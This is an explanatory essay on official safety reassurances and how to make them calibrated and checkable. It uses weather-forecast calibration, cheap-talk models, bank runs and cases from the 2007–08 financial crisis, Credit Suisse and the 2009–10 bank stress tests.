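# Official reassurance before system failures, and how to design calibrated safety statements

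## Why authorities reassure, and what a calibrated statement is

Official reassurance is a public statement by a person or body in authority that a danger is small, absent or under control. Central bankers, health ministers, space agencies and aircraft makers have all offered it shortly before things went badly wrong, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish statements of the same kind about their products. How much anyone can learn from such a statement depends on its wording. Here are two about the new coronavirus in the United States, both as of late February 2020:

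- The virus is "very much under control in the USA."
- There is a 30% chance that the country will have more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 31 March.

President Donald Trump tweeted the quoted words, as Quartz reported that week. The forecast underneath is invented. No case count could have disproved the tweet, because "under control" specifies no number or date, but anyone could have checked the forecast against the official count on 1 April.

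### Falsifiable and calibrated

A claim is falsifiable when its author says in advance what observation, by what date, would show it to be wrong. A single probability doesn't quite meet that standard. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right, because such events happen about three times in ten. A critic can refute a series of forecasts, though, by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. A speaker is calibrated when the two match, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occurs.

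Weather forecasters get this check on an enormous scale. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million forecasts of the probability of precipitation (the "PoP" of the title) with what fell at 734 American weather stations over two years. The forecasts came from the US National Weather Service and two private companies. In their notation, forecasts are well calibrated if

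p(x = 1 | f) = f for every f,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if it rained. In words: take all the occasions on which the forecaster said 20%, and it should have rained on 20% of them.

In an earlier check, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) found that the channel had given a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and that it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. To allow for luck, they accepted any observed frequency within 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N) of the stated probability f, where N is the number of forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would fall outside that margin only one time in a hundred. Here the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, and the channel overstated the chance of rain by more than 14. Bickel and Kim suspected that the cause was the software the channel's meteorologists used to edit the forecasts.

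Saying "there is no danger" amounts to forecasting a 0% chance of harm. A single contrary event makes 0% forecasts miscalibrated, however many earlier ones were right. Bickel and Kim consider this a good reason never to issue one.

Calibration has limits as a standard. A forecaster who quotes the long-run average chance of rain every day will be calibrated but won't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one, so methods of scoring forecasts also reward discrimination between the two. Calibration is also hard to check for disasters because they are rare. If an official correctly puts the yearly chance of some failure at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none will occur in twenty years, and in that case an official who wrongly said 0% would look just as good.

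### Lies, errors, misleading truths and overconfidence

People who feel deceived by a reassurance tend to call it a lie, even when it was something else, as it often is. The difference affects what an investigator would have to prove. In an invented case, engineers tell a minister that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this winter.

If the minister knows that the engineers found a danger and announces that they found none, that is a lie. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person so that the person will believe it. A false statement made sincerely is therefore not a lie, but a true statement can be one if the speaker believes it is false.

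If a faulty gauge had led the engineers to report one chance in a thousand, and the minister had repeated that figure to the public, the minister's statement would have been wrong but honest.

A minister might say that a dam passed its inspection in June, which is true, and leave out the crack that opened in September. Psychologists call this paltering. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define it as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and found it common in negotiations. Some philosophers would also call it lying, but on the traditional definition it is deception without a lie.

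Finally, the minister may say "the dam will hold" and believe it. This is overconfident, because the evidence supports 95% and the minister has claimed 100%. The dam will probably hold, and the minister will look wise. If it fails, a colleague who had published a 5% chance of failure would have made no mistake. An investigator can show overconfidence, whatever the motive, by comparing the statement with the evidence available that day. Showing that the minister lied would require evidence of what the minister privately believed.

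### The speaker's sum and the public's

Why would a minister who has the 5% figure prefer to say that the dam will hold? A crude model goes some way. Raising the alarm costs the speaker C now, in frightened residents, lost business and perhaps a name for crying wolf. If the speaker reassures and the dam then fails, which happens with probability p, the blame costs B. A speaker who weighs only these things reassures when

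C > pB.

The public has a different sum to do. It should want a warning when

p × (harm that the warning would prevent) > cost of the alarm.

An example with invented numbers shows how the speaker's interests can differ from the public's. If p is 5%, C is 10 and B is 100, the speaker faces a certain loss of 10 from warning and an expected loss of 5 from reassuring, and so reassures. Suppose the failure would do 1,000 of harm, a warning would prevent 60% of that, and the alarm would itself do the public 10 of harm. The warning would then prevent an expected 30 of harm (5% of 600), which is more than the 10 it causes, so the public is better off with the warning.

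| | Cost of the alarm | Expected loss it avoids | Warning worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 10 | 5 | 10% |
| Public | 10 | 30 | 1.7% |

At probabilities between 1.7% and 10%, then, a well-informed and well-meaning official has reason to reassure people who would be better off warned. The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that an alarm harms both sides equally, but in banking, for example, a warning may itself set off a run (a rush of depositors or lenders to withdraw money), which can cause the public very large losses.

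Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, worked through a more detailed version for heavy rain in the English county of Devon. They used two tables of losses, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster worried about embarrassment. In both tables, failing to warn of the heaviest rain carried a loss of 100. A red warning followed by hardly any rain carried a loss of 25 for the public and 70 for the forecaster. They then computed which colour of warning would keep average losses lowest, given how well past forecasts had predicted rain. A red warning was best for the public whenever the most common result among 51 runs of the weather model was 20 millimetres or more, but it was never best for the forecaster.

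The warning rule in the software of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, behaved much like the imaginary forecaster, producing only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14. The similarity is only suggestive, because the loss tables were hypothetical and the Met Office had not derived its rule from any stated losses. Economou and colleagues criticized that omission, arguing that an agency's position is weak if it cannot put figures on the losses and show them to outsiders.

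The public's rule produces many false alarms. When warnings are issued at a 5% probability, nineteen in twenty come to nothing. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, accepted false alarms for the alerts that reach people seconds before the ground shakes. They simulated a system that had perfect information about each earthquake's size and position and sent an alert only when damaging shaking was more likely than not. With the damage threshold set at very strong shaking, and excluding the many small tremors for which it correctly sent no alert, the system missed damaging shaking in 63% of cases, alerted correctly in 25% and gave false alarms in 12%. Users who lose little by ducking under a table unnecessarily do better to ask for alerts at a much lower threshold.

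### What a remedy can change

With the invented numbers, the minister would issue the warning if C fell below 5 or if B rose above 200.

A backstop, meaning money or help committed in advance to those whom bad news would hurt, lowers C. Better information about the public might also lower it, since the calculation uses the cost that the speaker expects. Jody Lanard, a risk communication consultant who has advised the World Health Organization, told Quartz that officials should aim to bring the public to their own level of fear, and that this is "incredibly hard to do if you're afraid of public fear". Disaster researchers have studied whether the public actually panics, a question that also arises in the British beef crisis.

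Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness avoids about $15 of damage. A politician who believes this will see little to gain from drawing attention to a danger early. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the interpretation that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities supported spending on prevention, even if it meant less relief or higher taxes, and ballot measures for prevention passed as often as other measures did. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. Both findings can be true if voters want prevention but seldom hear which politicians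 funded it. Neither study measured how much a public warning hurts a politician (C), so extending their findings from budgets to public statements is a guess, but it's plausible that speakers may overestimate C.

Raising B through legal penalties or dismissal, the obvious remedy, can overshoot. In the example, once B passes 600, the speaker's threshold for warning drops below the public's, and the speaker issues warnings for self-protection that do not serve the public.

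The sum also ignores the chance that the speaker may escape blame after a failure. Someone who said "under control" can explain afterwards that the system worked as designed under extraordinary conditions. If vague wording cuts the chance of being blamed after a failure to one in five, the expected penalty for reassuring falls from 5 to 1. So how clearly others can check a statement matters as much as the size of the penalty, and the speaker usually chooses the wording.

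### Cheap talk

The public can work out that officials face this calculation, and discount what they hear. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not in itself harm the sender, whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has reason to describe her ability truthfully, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, "my ability is high" carries no information, because she would say it either way. This hurts Sally if she is able, since a less able applicant could say the same thing. Similarly, an official who would say "under control" in any event will find it hard to convince anyone when it is true.

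In most cases, the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the classic paper on such cases, shows that the informed side can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative these ranges can be.

An example with invented figures shows why. It uses the standard version of the model, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) set out in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a danger may lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and the public prepares for the average danger that a message implies. The official knows the true value and would like people to prepare for 10 points less. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the official would understate it. It can trust a choice between two messages, "calm" for anything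 below 70 and "alarm" for anything above. People prepare for 35 when they hear "calm" and for 85 when they hear "alarm". At a true value of exactly 70, the official wants them to prepare for 60, which is 25 away from either response. Below 70 "calm" suits the official better, and above 70 "alarm" does, so the official gains nothing by lying. No finer division is credible. If the official wants to understate the danger by 25 points or more, even these two messages stop being credible and the public learns nothing.

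The "calm" band is more than twice as wide as the other, so the reassuring message is also the less informative one. Stein (1989) applied the same reasoning to the US central bank in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*. He argued that because the bank would like to manipulate expectations, it can credibly announce its goals only as ranges.

Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and also to question one another less. The lack of questioning is the greater worry here, because a listener who takes "calm" at face value will prepare too little. A speaker can make a safety statement credible by putting a named event, a date and a probability on record, and accepting a penalty if a series of such forecasts proves inaccurate.

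### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Quartz set two other statements beside Trump's tweet. Chinese health authorities had called the spread of the virus "preventable and controllable" days before the government locked down Wuhan, and South Korea's president had said "well under control" a week before a surge in cases. These examples can't show how often such statements are wrong, because a journalist chose them after the trouble was visible. Suppose officials give 1,000 reassurances, each about a danger with a 5% chance of occurring. About 50 will be followed by disaster. A historian who studies only those disasters will find a reassurance before every one and could easily conclude that officials are always wrong, even though the other 950 or so reassurances were followed by no disaster.

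The famous cases of the past half-century, from the space shuttle to the 2008 crash, are remembered because they ended in failure. They are good evidence of what the speakers knew, what they stood to lose, and whether their wording could be checked. Estimating how often reassurances prove wrong would require counting every statement, including those nobody had reason to remember, as Bickel and colleagues did with rain forecasts.

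## The Federal Reserve and the Treasury before the 2008 crash

By late March 2007, borrowers were falling behind at a fast-rising rate on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, and several of the lenders had collapsed. On 28 March, Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank), told Congress that the effect on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". The same day, Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told a House subcommittee that "it appears to be contained". *Early 2007*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, quotes both men.

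Paulson had already told reporters in Tokyo three weeks earlier that credit problems were "largely contained", according to FloorDaily's *U.S. Treasury Sec. Says Housing Risk Contained* (2007). Bernanke returned to the subject on 17 May in a speech, *The Subprime Mortgage Market* (2007). He expected more defaults that year and the next, but he said "we do not expect significant spillovers" and saw no serious damage to banks.

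A recession began in December 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Neither official had said how large losses would have to be, or by what date, for the problem to count as uncontained. Senator Charles Schumer, who had chaired the March hearing, told Bernanke at a later session of the Joint Economic Committee that the subprime mess "has not been contained", which was obvious by then.

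### What the Fed believed in private

The Fed's interest-rate committee publishes transcripts of its meetings five years later. It met a week before Bernanke testified, so anyone can now compare his testimony with the transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 20–21, 2007*.

Fed officials were uneasy but not alarmed. William Dudley, who ran the Fed's dealings in financial markets, saw "few signs of significant contagion" from subprime loans to other kinds of credit. Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor, thought the media had overplayed the subject. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, put the money at risk from subprime defaults at about $50 billion, a small sum compared with the value of the stock market. But he said that the risk of a recession "has probably gone up a bit". He thought the economy's sustainable growth rate might have fallen and that financial markets could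 amplify any bad news. He also noted that unemployment had never stopped rising after an increase as small as the one the staff were forecasting. Timothy Geithner, head of the New York Fed, described a "dark scenario" in which tighter credit would reduce demand for houses, prices would fall further and the whole economy would slow. He called its probability small but higher than before.

In the *FRBNY Blackbook* (2007), a confidential New York Fed briefing dated 19 March, Geithner's staff gave an 85% probability that the economy would keep expanding through 2008, down from 87% in January. They did not expect the subprime problems to spread. Their best guess, which they called "very tentative", was that the correction was half over.

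Congress received most of this in some form. The full text of Bernanke's *The economic outlook* (2007) includes warnings that subprime loans could worsen the housing slump, that the slump could spread to jobs and consumer spending, and that uncertainty had grown in recent weeks. His statement was less confident than people who remember only the word "contained" believe. But he left out two things that would have helped his listeners.

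Congress heard that things "could" go wrong but not how likely that was, and "could" might mean one chance in six or one in a hundred. If Bernanke had said that his New York colleagues saw about a 15% chance of the expansion ending before 2009, the recession would not have proved them wrong, and legislators would have known that the danger was worth preparing for.

Bernanke also left out the limits of the Fed's data. At the March meeting Richard Fisher, head of the Dallas branch, had asked about "alt-A" mortgages, a grade between subprime and prime. By his figures they made up about a fifth of the money lent to home buyers in 2006, and 81% of them involved little or no documentation. Dudley replied that the information on them was "not very good" and that people disagreed about what an alt-A loan even was. Eight days later, to support his view that the problem would stay contained, Bernanke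 pointed out that prime and fixed-rate loans were performing well, but he didn't mention alt-A. The Fed had seen little sign of trouble in alt-A loans partly because it had little reliable information about them. Bernanke did better on this point in his May speech, where he noted that serious delinquencies had risen somewhat in some near-prime categories.

### Mostly error

Transcripts of the Federal Reserve's 2007 meetings suggest that Bernanke believed his public reassurances. In May he told colleagues that he saw "good fundamental reasons to think that growth will be moderate" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Calculated Risk, *2007 Fed Transcripts*, 2013). In December, as the recession was beginning, he told them that he did not expect insolvency among major financial institutions (IBTimes UK, *Transcripts Show Fed Failed to Pick Up Warning Signs of 2007 Recession*). At the same meeting,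 the Fed's staff forecast that the economy would avoid a recession (Inquirer, *Transcripts show Fed underestimated crisis in 2007*). The meetings were private, so the speakers had no need to reassure the public. The members knew that historians would eventually read the transcripts, but that would have given them a reason to sound more worried than they were.

Some Fed officials were worried about housing. Calculated Risk quotes Janet Yellen, then head of the San Francisco Fed, calling it a "600-pound gorilla in the room" in June 2007. Bernanke had said in September 2006 that he was less confident than some colleagues that problems in housing would not spill over, according to MPR News' *Documents show how Fed missed housing bust* (2012). These remarks show that some officials took the danger seriously as a possibility, but not that anyone expected the crash and hid it.

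The March transcript records some worry about how to word public statements, mostly on interest rates. Geithner spoke of the "delicate task" of acknowledging the greater risks without leading investors to bet on early rate cuts. Managing expectations in this way may explain why the testimony was so guarded about the outlook, but it is different from telling people that mortgages were safe to keep them calm.

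The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials knew subprime lending was deteriorating but misjudged the risk to the financial system. Odion-Esene's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector* quotes the commission's overall verdict that financiers and regulators ignored warnings: "Theirs was a big miss, not a stumble." On this evidence, the statements of 2007 were mainly an honest error, worded with more confidence than the data justified. There is less evidence that Paulson was sincere, because the Treasury publishes no transcripts comparable to the Fed's.

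It is less clear how much a better warning would have helped so late. William Poole, a committee member in 2007, told CNBC in 2013 that only action against subprime lending in 2004 to 2006 would have changed the outcome, The New York Times reported.

The officials estimated how much subprime borrowers would fail to repay and checked whether other borrowers were defaulting too, but these measures did not capture the risk in how financial firms funded their mortgage investments. Many used very short-term loans, including repo, in which a firm borrows cash against securities that it promises to buy back, often the next day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that this funding, which the market had thought was stable, was as vulnerable to runs as other short-term borrowing. A modest loss on mortgages could therefore bring down a firm if its lenders all refused to renew their loans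 at once.

### How a run can fulfil itself

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed how a run can destroy a healthy bank. The following example of a small bank uses invented numbers and adds a loss on hurried sales to their model.

A hundred people deposit $1,000 each in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out the other $80,000 for a year, after which the borrowers will repay $88,000. It promises every depositor $1,000 on demand or $1,050 at the end of the year. In a normal year, 20 people need their money early. The bank pays them from its cash, and the loan repayments cover the $84,000 it owes the other 80.

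If more than 20 depositors want to withdraw their money, the bank has to sell loans quickly, and buyers pay only 60 cents for each dollar lent. To pay one more depositor $1,000, it must sell about $1,667 of loans, which leaves less for those who stay.

| Depositors who withdraw early | What each of the others gets at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1,050 |
| 29 | $1,007 |
| 30 | $995 |
| 50 | $660 |
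| 68 or more | nothing |

A depositor does best to wait if they expect fewer than 30 people to withdraw, and to withdraw before the others if they expect 30 or more. Either expectation can prove correct, because a bank with the same loans and borrowers pays in full if everyone expects calm and fails if everyone expects a run. Even a rumour that the depositors know is false can cause a run if each thinks the others believe it.

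Finance has a stronger argument for reassurance than almost any other field because a forecast of a bank run, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect whether it happens. An official who honestly thinks there is a 10% chance of a run on this bank, and says so, may frighten 30 depositors into leaving and make the run certain. Equally, "the bank is sound" can become true because people believe it.

This argument was weak in March 2007, because Bernanke was describing the whole economy and not a particular bank with nervous lenders, but it was strong by September 2008.

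### Lehman Brothers and the missing reason

Bernanke testified to Congress on 23 and 24 September 2008, about a week after Lehman went bankrupt. He indicated that the authorities had let the firm fail because others in the market had had time to prepare. Two years later, according to *Bernanke rues Fed's subprime failure* (Barr, 2010), he instead told the inquiry commission that the Fed had had no means of saving Lehman. He said he had withheld this because admitting it "could have reduced confidence in the system even further" and might have led to runs on other firms. "I regret not being more straightforward there," he said.

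The speaker's own later account is evidence that he had been managing confidence. His statement about the market's preparations may have been true, but he left out what he later called the real reason, which comes close to paltering. His fear was reasonable, because lenders to the remaining investment banks would have had good cause to flee if they had learned that the Fed could not save such a firm. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, failed within days of the testimony, and Wachovia, another large bank, needed a rescue within a week.

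Bernanke's cautious earlier testimony contributed to what he called "the myth we had a way of saving Lehman", and it made his 2010 correction look like a change of story. The day before that correction, Lehman's former chief executive, Dick Fuld, had told the commission that the Fed could have kept the firm alive and chose not to. The economist Laurence Ball reviewed the records in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) and agreed with Fuld, arguing that Lehman had enough collateral and that the Fed had the legal power to lend. Bernanke and his colleagues reject this, but if Ball is right, the misleading account was the one Bernanke gave in 2010.

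### When every bank is declared sound

The argument that officials should reassure the public to prevent bank runs assumes that depositors believe them. But if officials would call any bank sound, depositors learn nothing from the announcement.

Suppose that some banks of the kind described above have made bad loans. Those loans will repay only $56,000, so each of the 80 depositors who wait will get $700. Nobody outside the authorities can tell a bad bank from a good one. If depositors think that one bank in ten is bad, waiting is worth on average

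0.9 × $1,050 + 0.1 × $700 = $1,015,

which is more than the $1,000 they could have today, so they stay. Then a well-known bank fails, and they come to think that two in ten are bad. Waiting is now worth $980, and they leave.

Suppose depositors believe that two in ten banks are bad, and the authorities announce that all ten are sound. Depositors learn nothing from this, because the authorities would have said it whether or not it was true. In a calm period, depositors would have left their money in the banks anyway, but in a panic they withdraw it despite the announcement, and the eight good banks fail along with the two bad ones. To save the eight, officials would have to publish evidence that a bad bank could not produce, even though this would expose the other two. Silence doesn't solve the problem either, because once officials routinely vouch for banks, depositors will rush to withdraw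 their money from the first one officials don't vouch for.

A public announcement may calm depositors at a good bank even if it contains no news. Depositors worry about what the others will do as well as about the bank itself, and when everyone hears the announcement, each can expect the others to be calmer. The effect is possible in the model but fragile, since the announcement can just as easily make everyone wonder what prompted it.

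The famous success of official reassurance is President Franklin Roosevelt's radio talk of March 1933, after which Americans queued to put their cash back into the banks. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber (2009) gives most of the credit to a new law that let the Fed back the reopened banks, in effect guaranteeing deposits. On his account, the talk worked because there was money to back it. Such a backstop reduces what depositors could lose by leaving their money in the bank, as the designers of the 2009 American bank stress tests also understood.

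When an official falsely reassures depositors at a failing bank, the people who trust the reassurance bear the loss. At the bad bank, depositors who believe the official and wait get $700, while those who ignore the official get $1,000. The reassurance still leaves depositors as a group better off than a full run would, because hurried sales destroy value.

### The Bear Stearns funds

In early 2007 Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin were running two hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns that had borrowed heavily to buy securities built from subprime mortgages. Tannin wrote to Cioffi between their personal email accounts, in a message that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's archive dates to 22 April. He said that the position "looks pretty damn ugly" and that if an analyst's new figures were anywhere close to accurate, "I think we should close the Funds now". Three days later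 he told investors on a conference call that "we're very comfortable with exactly where we are", and Cioffi said that the funds would probably end the year with a gain.

In this case the private record contradicts the public statement, unlike the Fed's in 2007. The two managers also had money and careers at stake. Tannin told investors in March that he was adding his own money to the funds, but he never did, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Cioffi moved $2 million of his own money out of the riskier fund that spring.

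They could have made the same defence as Bernanke, that candour would cause a run. That defence had some merit. When the funds' repo lenders demanded more cash in June, the funds had to sell securities at distressed prices, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how the sales destroyed what confidence remained. But the funds' assets really had lost much of their value, so the funds resembled the bad bank in the example. Investors also put millions more into them shortly after the April call. Calming the depositors of a sound bank may protect them, but these new investors were taking on a share of existing investors' losses. Both funds filed for bankruptcy on 31 July.

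Even so, a jury acquitted both men of fraud in November 2009. Tannin's email was conditional ("if" the figures were right), and he could have changed his mind about the figures within three days. Because "comfortable" describes a feeling, prosecutors would have had to prove what he felt that Wednesday. His claim to be adding his own money was much easier to check, because bank records could show whether he had. In 2012, the two men settled the regulator's civil case for a total of about $1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

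### Credit Suisse, March 2023

A reassurance can mislead even when it is accurate and backed by money. On 15 March 2023, shares in Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, fell by as much as 30%. That evening the Swiss National Bank and the regulator FINMA said in a joint statement that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for banks of its importance, and that the central bank would lend to it if necessary. Within hours Credit Suisse announced that it would borrow up to 50 billion francs, but customers kept withdrawing money. Four days after the statement, the authorities pushed Credit Suisse into a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs, and FINMA wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds.

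The claim about capital has held up fairly well. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had acted unlawfully in cancelling the bonds, partly because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements at the time. FINMA appealed. But in 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry had criticized a 2017 concession that made the bank's capital look stronger than it otherwise would have.

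But the requirements measure whether a bank has enough capital and ready money under rules set in advance. People reading the statement wanted to know whether Credit Suisse would survive, which depended on whether its customers stayed, and the authorities had reason to doubt that they would. The Financial Times later reported that officials arranging the emergency loan told the bank's leaders in the same conversation that it would be merging with UBS. If so, the statement was accurate about the requirements but left out the fact that mattered most to an investor. Bondholders who relied on it lost everything, at least until the court's ruling, while depositors who did so lost nothing.

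### Forecasts that nobody chose for their failure

Economic forecasts allow the full count that famous cases can't, because forecasters publish them for many countries every year.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a period with 153 recessions. The average private forecast had predicted five of them by April of the preceding year. Official forecasts, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), were nearly identical. *The Economist Who Cried Wolf* (2019), by Andrew Brigden of the research firm Fathom Consulting, examined the IMF's record on 469 downturns in 194 countries since 1988. The IMF had predicted four of them by the spring of the preceding year, and 111, less than a quarter, by the spring of the year of the downturn.

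The form of the forecasts partly explains this poor record. Recessions occur in roughly one year in ten in the 63-country sample, so a forecaster who publishes only the most likely figure for growth will nearly always predict growth and will be right about nine times in ten. The New York Fed's central forecast in March 2007 was also for growth, and readers could tell that the bank saw a real chance of something worse only from the 85% probability beside it. Counts of missed recessions show that forecasters are bad at telling dangerous years from ordinary ones, but they can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because a single growth figure contains no probability to check.

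Private forecasts resemble official ones, which is useful evidence about official forecasters' motives. If the IMF missed recessions because it was afraid of causing panic, private economists with less reason to worry about that should have done better, and they didn't. This inference isn't conclusive, since private forecasters may copy the IMF, and those employed by banks may have their own reasons for optimism. An and colleagues found that forecasters also miss strong booms, which suggests that they are generally slow to absorb news. That explanation fits the Fed of 2007 better than concealment does.

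*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun et al., 2021), a later IMF study of its own forecasts, found little bias in the short-term figures, but the forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. In up to half of the countries, assuming that growth would continue at its recent average would have been more accurate.

Officials sometimes predict a recession that never comes. In March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed's staff forecast a mild recession starting later that year. The Fed published the forecast in its minutes three weeks later, while depositors were still nervous, and the main US share index fell by less than 1% that day. By July the staff had dropped the forecast.

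## Bank stress tests in the United States in 2009 and Europe in 2010

In February 2009, with investors still wary of the big American banks, the Fed and other bank supervisors decided to publish figures rather than simply vouch for the banks. They ran a stress test, which estimates what banks would lose in a specified bad scenario, and released the results for each bank by name, although supervisors normally keep such findings confidential. European supervisors published a less severe test in July 2010, and two of the banks that passed it needed billions more in capital within a year.

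### The American test

Supervisors used two scenarios to test whether all 19 US-owned banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets had enough capital. Together, these groups held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Capital is what would be left for a bank's owners after it paid everyone it owed. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors are in danger.

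| | Forecasters' consensus | Adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2009 | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| Economic growth, 2010 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment, 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Unemployment, 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| House prices, 2009 | −14% | −22% |
| House prices, 2010 | −4% | −7% |

The Fed published the method on 24 April, two weeks before the results, in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). It gave rough odds for the adverse scenario. Judging by forecasters' past errors, there was about a 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the scenario. The forecasters' own stated odds implied about a 15% chance that growth and unemployment would both be at least as bad. Readers could use these odds to judge how severe the test was, which they could not do from the word "adverse" alone. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in the adverse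 scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, which was lower.

Each bank began by estimating its own losses. Bernanke (2009) described in a speech how more than 150 examiners and analysts then challenged over-optimistic assumptions, adjusted the figures and applied the same statistical models to every bank.

On 7 May the Fed released the results in a second paper with the same title. In the adverse scenario the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in any two years since 1920, including the worst of the Depression. Revenue and existing capital would absorb most of the losses, but ten banks needed another $185 billion to finish 2010 with the capital buffer supervisors wanted. Asset sales, share conversions and good first-quarter earnings had already covered $110 billion, leaving $75 billion to raise by 9 November.

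The Treasury had promised in February to supply any capital that private investors would not. Under the announced terms, a bank could sell the Treasury preferred shares that paid a 9% dividend and could later convert to ordinary shares at a 10% discount to the early-February price. The dividend gave banks a reason to try private investors first, and most did. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported. The Treasury closed the programme that month without investing anything through it, although GMAC, a car-loan company, needed money from another bailout fund.

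The supervisors were candid about the test, within limits. Bernanke stressed that it was "not a solvency test", and the supervisors counted capital that the Treasury had already put into the banks. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bailout for Congress, noted that the supervisors had released results only for the adverse scenario. The loss figures were also hard to refute, because they were estimates for a recession that did not quite occur. Outsiders could still check the assumptions and see whether each bank raised the money it needed by the deadline.

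### How investors responded

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, measured how far the banks' share prices moved in the three days around each announcement, beyond what their usual relationship with the financial sector would predict. They split the 18 listed banks into those that turned out to be short of capital and those that did not.

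| Event | Banks short of capital | Other tested banks |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury sets its terms and Bernanke plays down nationalization, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Supervisors release the results, 6–8 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

The larger jump came ten weeks before the results were released, on news of how the government would treat weak banks. The cost of insuring weak banks' debts also fell, by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the stronger banks. Peristiani and colleagues took this as a sign that lenders, and not only shareholders, were relieved that nationalization was unlikely. Publishing the method produced no consistent response among the tested banks.

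Analysts had expected a total shortfall of $100–200 billion, so the $75 billion that supervisors announced was good news, and shares in the weak banks rose again. Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's share price jump in February to estimate the shortfall investors had expected, and found that banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse in May. They concluded that investors already knew which banks were weak but not how weak.

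These effects are large, but the sample is small and they may be overstated. Peristiani and colleagues estimated how each bank's shares usually moved with the sector from the year to June 2007, before the crisis. If the weak banks' shares had since become more sensitive to general market news, some of the apparent reaction was a larger response to a rising market.

### The European test

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated the EU's national supervisors, tested 22 banks in 2009 and kept the results secret. On 23 July 2010 it published a test of 91 banks from 20 countries, which held 65% of the EU's banking assets. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), only seven would fall below the pass mark in the worst scenario, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. The seven were five Spanish savings banks,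 Germany's Hypo Real Estate and the Agricultural Bank of Greece.

Investors that summer worried most about government debt. Supervisors marked down only the government bonds that banks held for trading, by 23.1% for Greece, 14.1% for Portugal, 12.8% for Ireland and 4.7% for Germany. Banks kept most of their government bonds in the "banking book", where they generally don't record a loss when the market price falls. CEBS also assumed that no government would default.

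A bank with €10 billion of Greek bonds, €1 billion of them held for trading, would have lost €231 million in the test. If supervisors had marked down all its bonds at the same rate, it would have lost €2.31 billion. In 2012 Greece cut the face value of its privately held bonds by more than half.

Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed the test. In November, as Irish banks lost deposits and the cost of supporting them overwhelmed the government, Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue package from the EU, the IMF and others. The following March, the Irish central bank ran a harsher test and told Allied Irish to raise €13.3 billion in capital and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion. Each figure was larger than the total capital shortfall CEBS had found across Europe.

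Like the Swiss statement about Credit Suisse, a pass from CEBS was a claim about capital under stated rules, but readers could easily take it to mean more. CEBS had not tested whether the banks could withstand a run, and the 91 banks it tested did not include Anglo Irish Bank, the costliest of the Irish failures.

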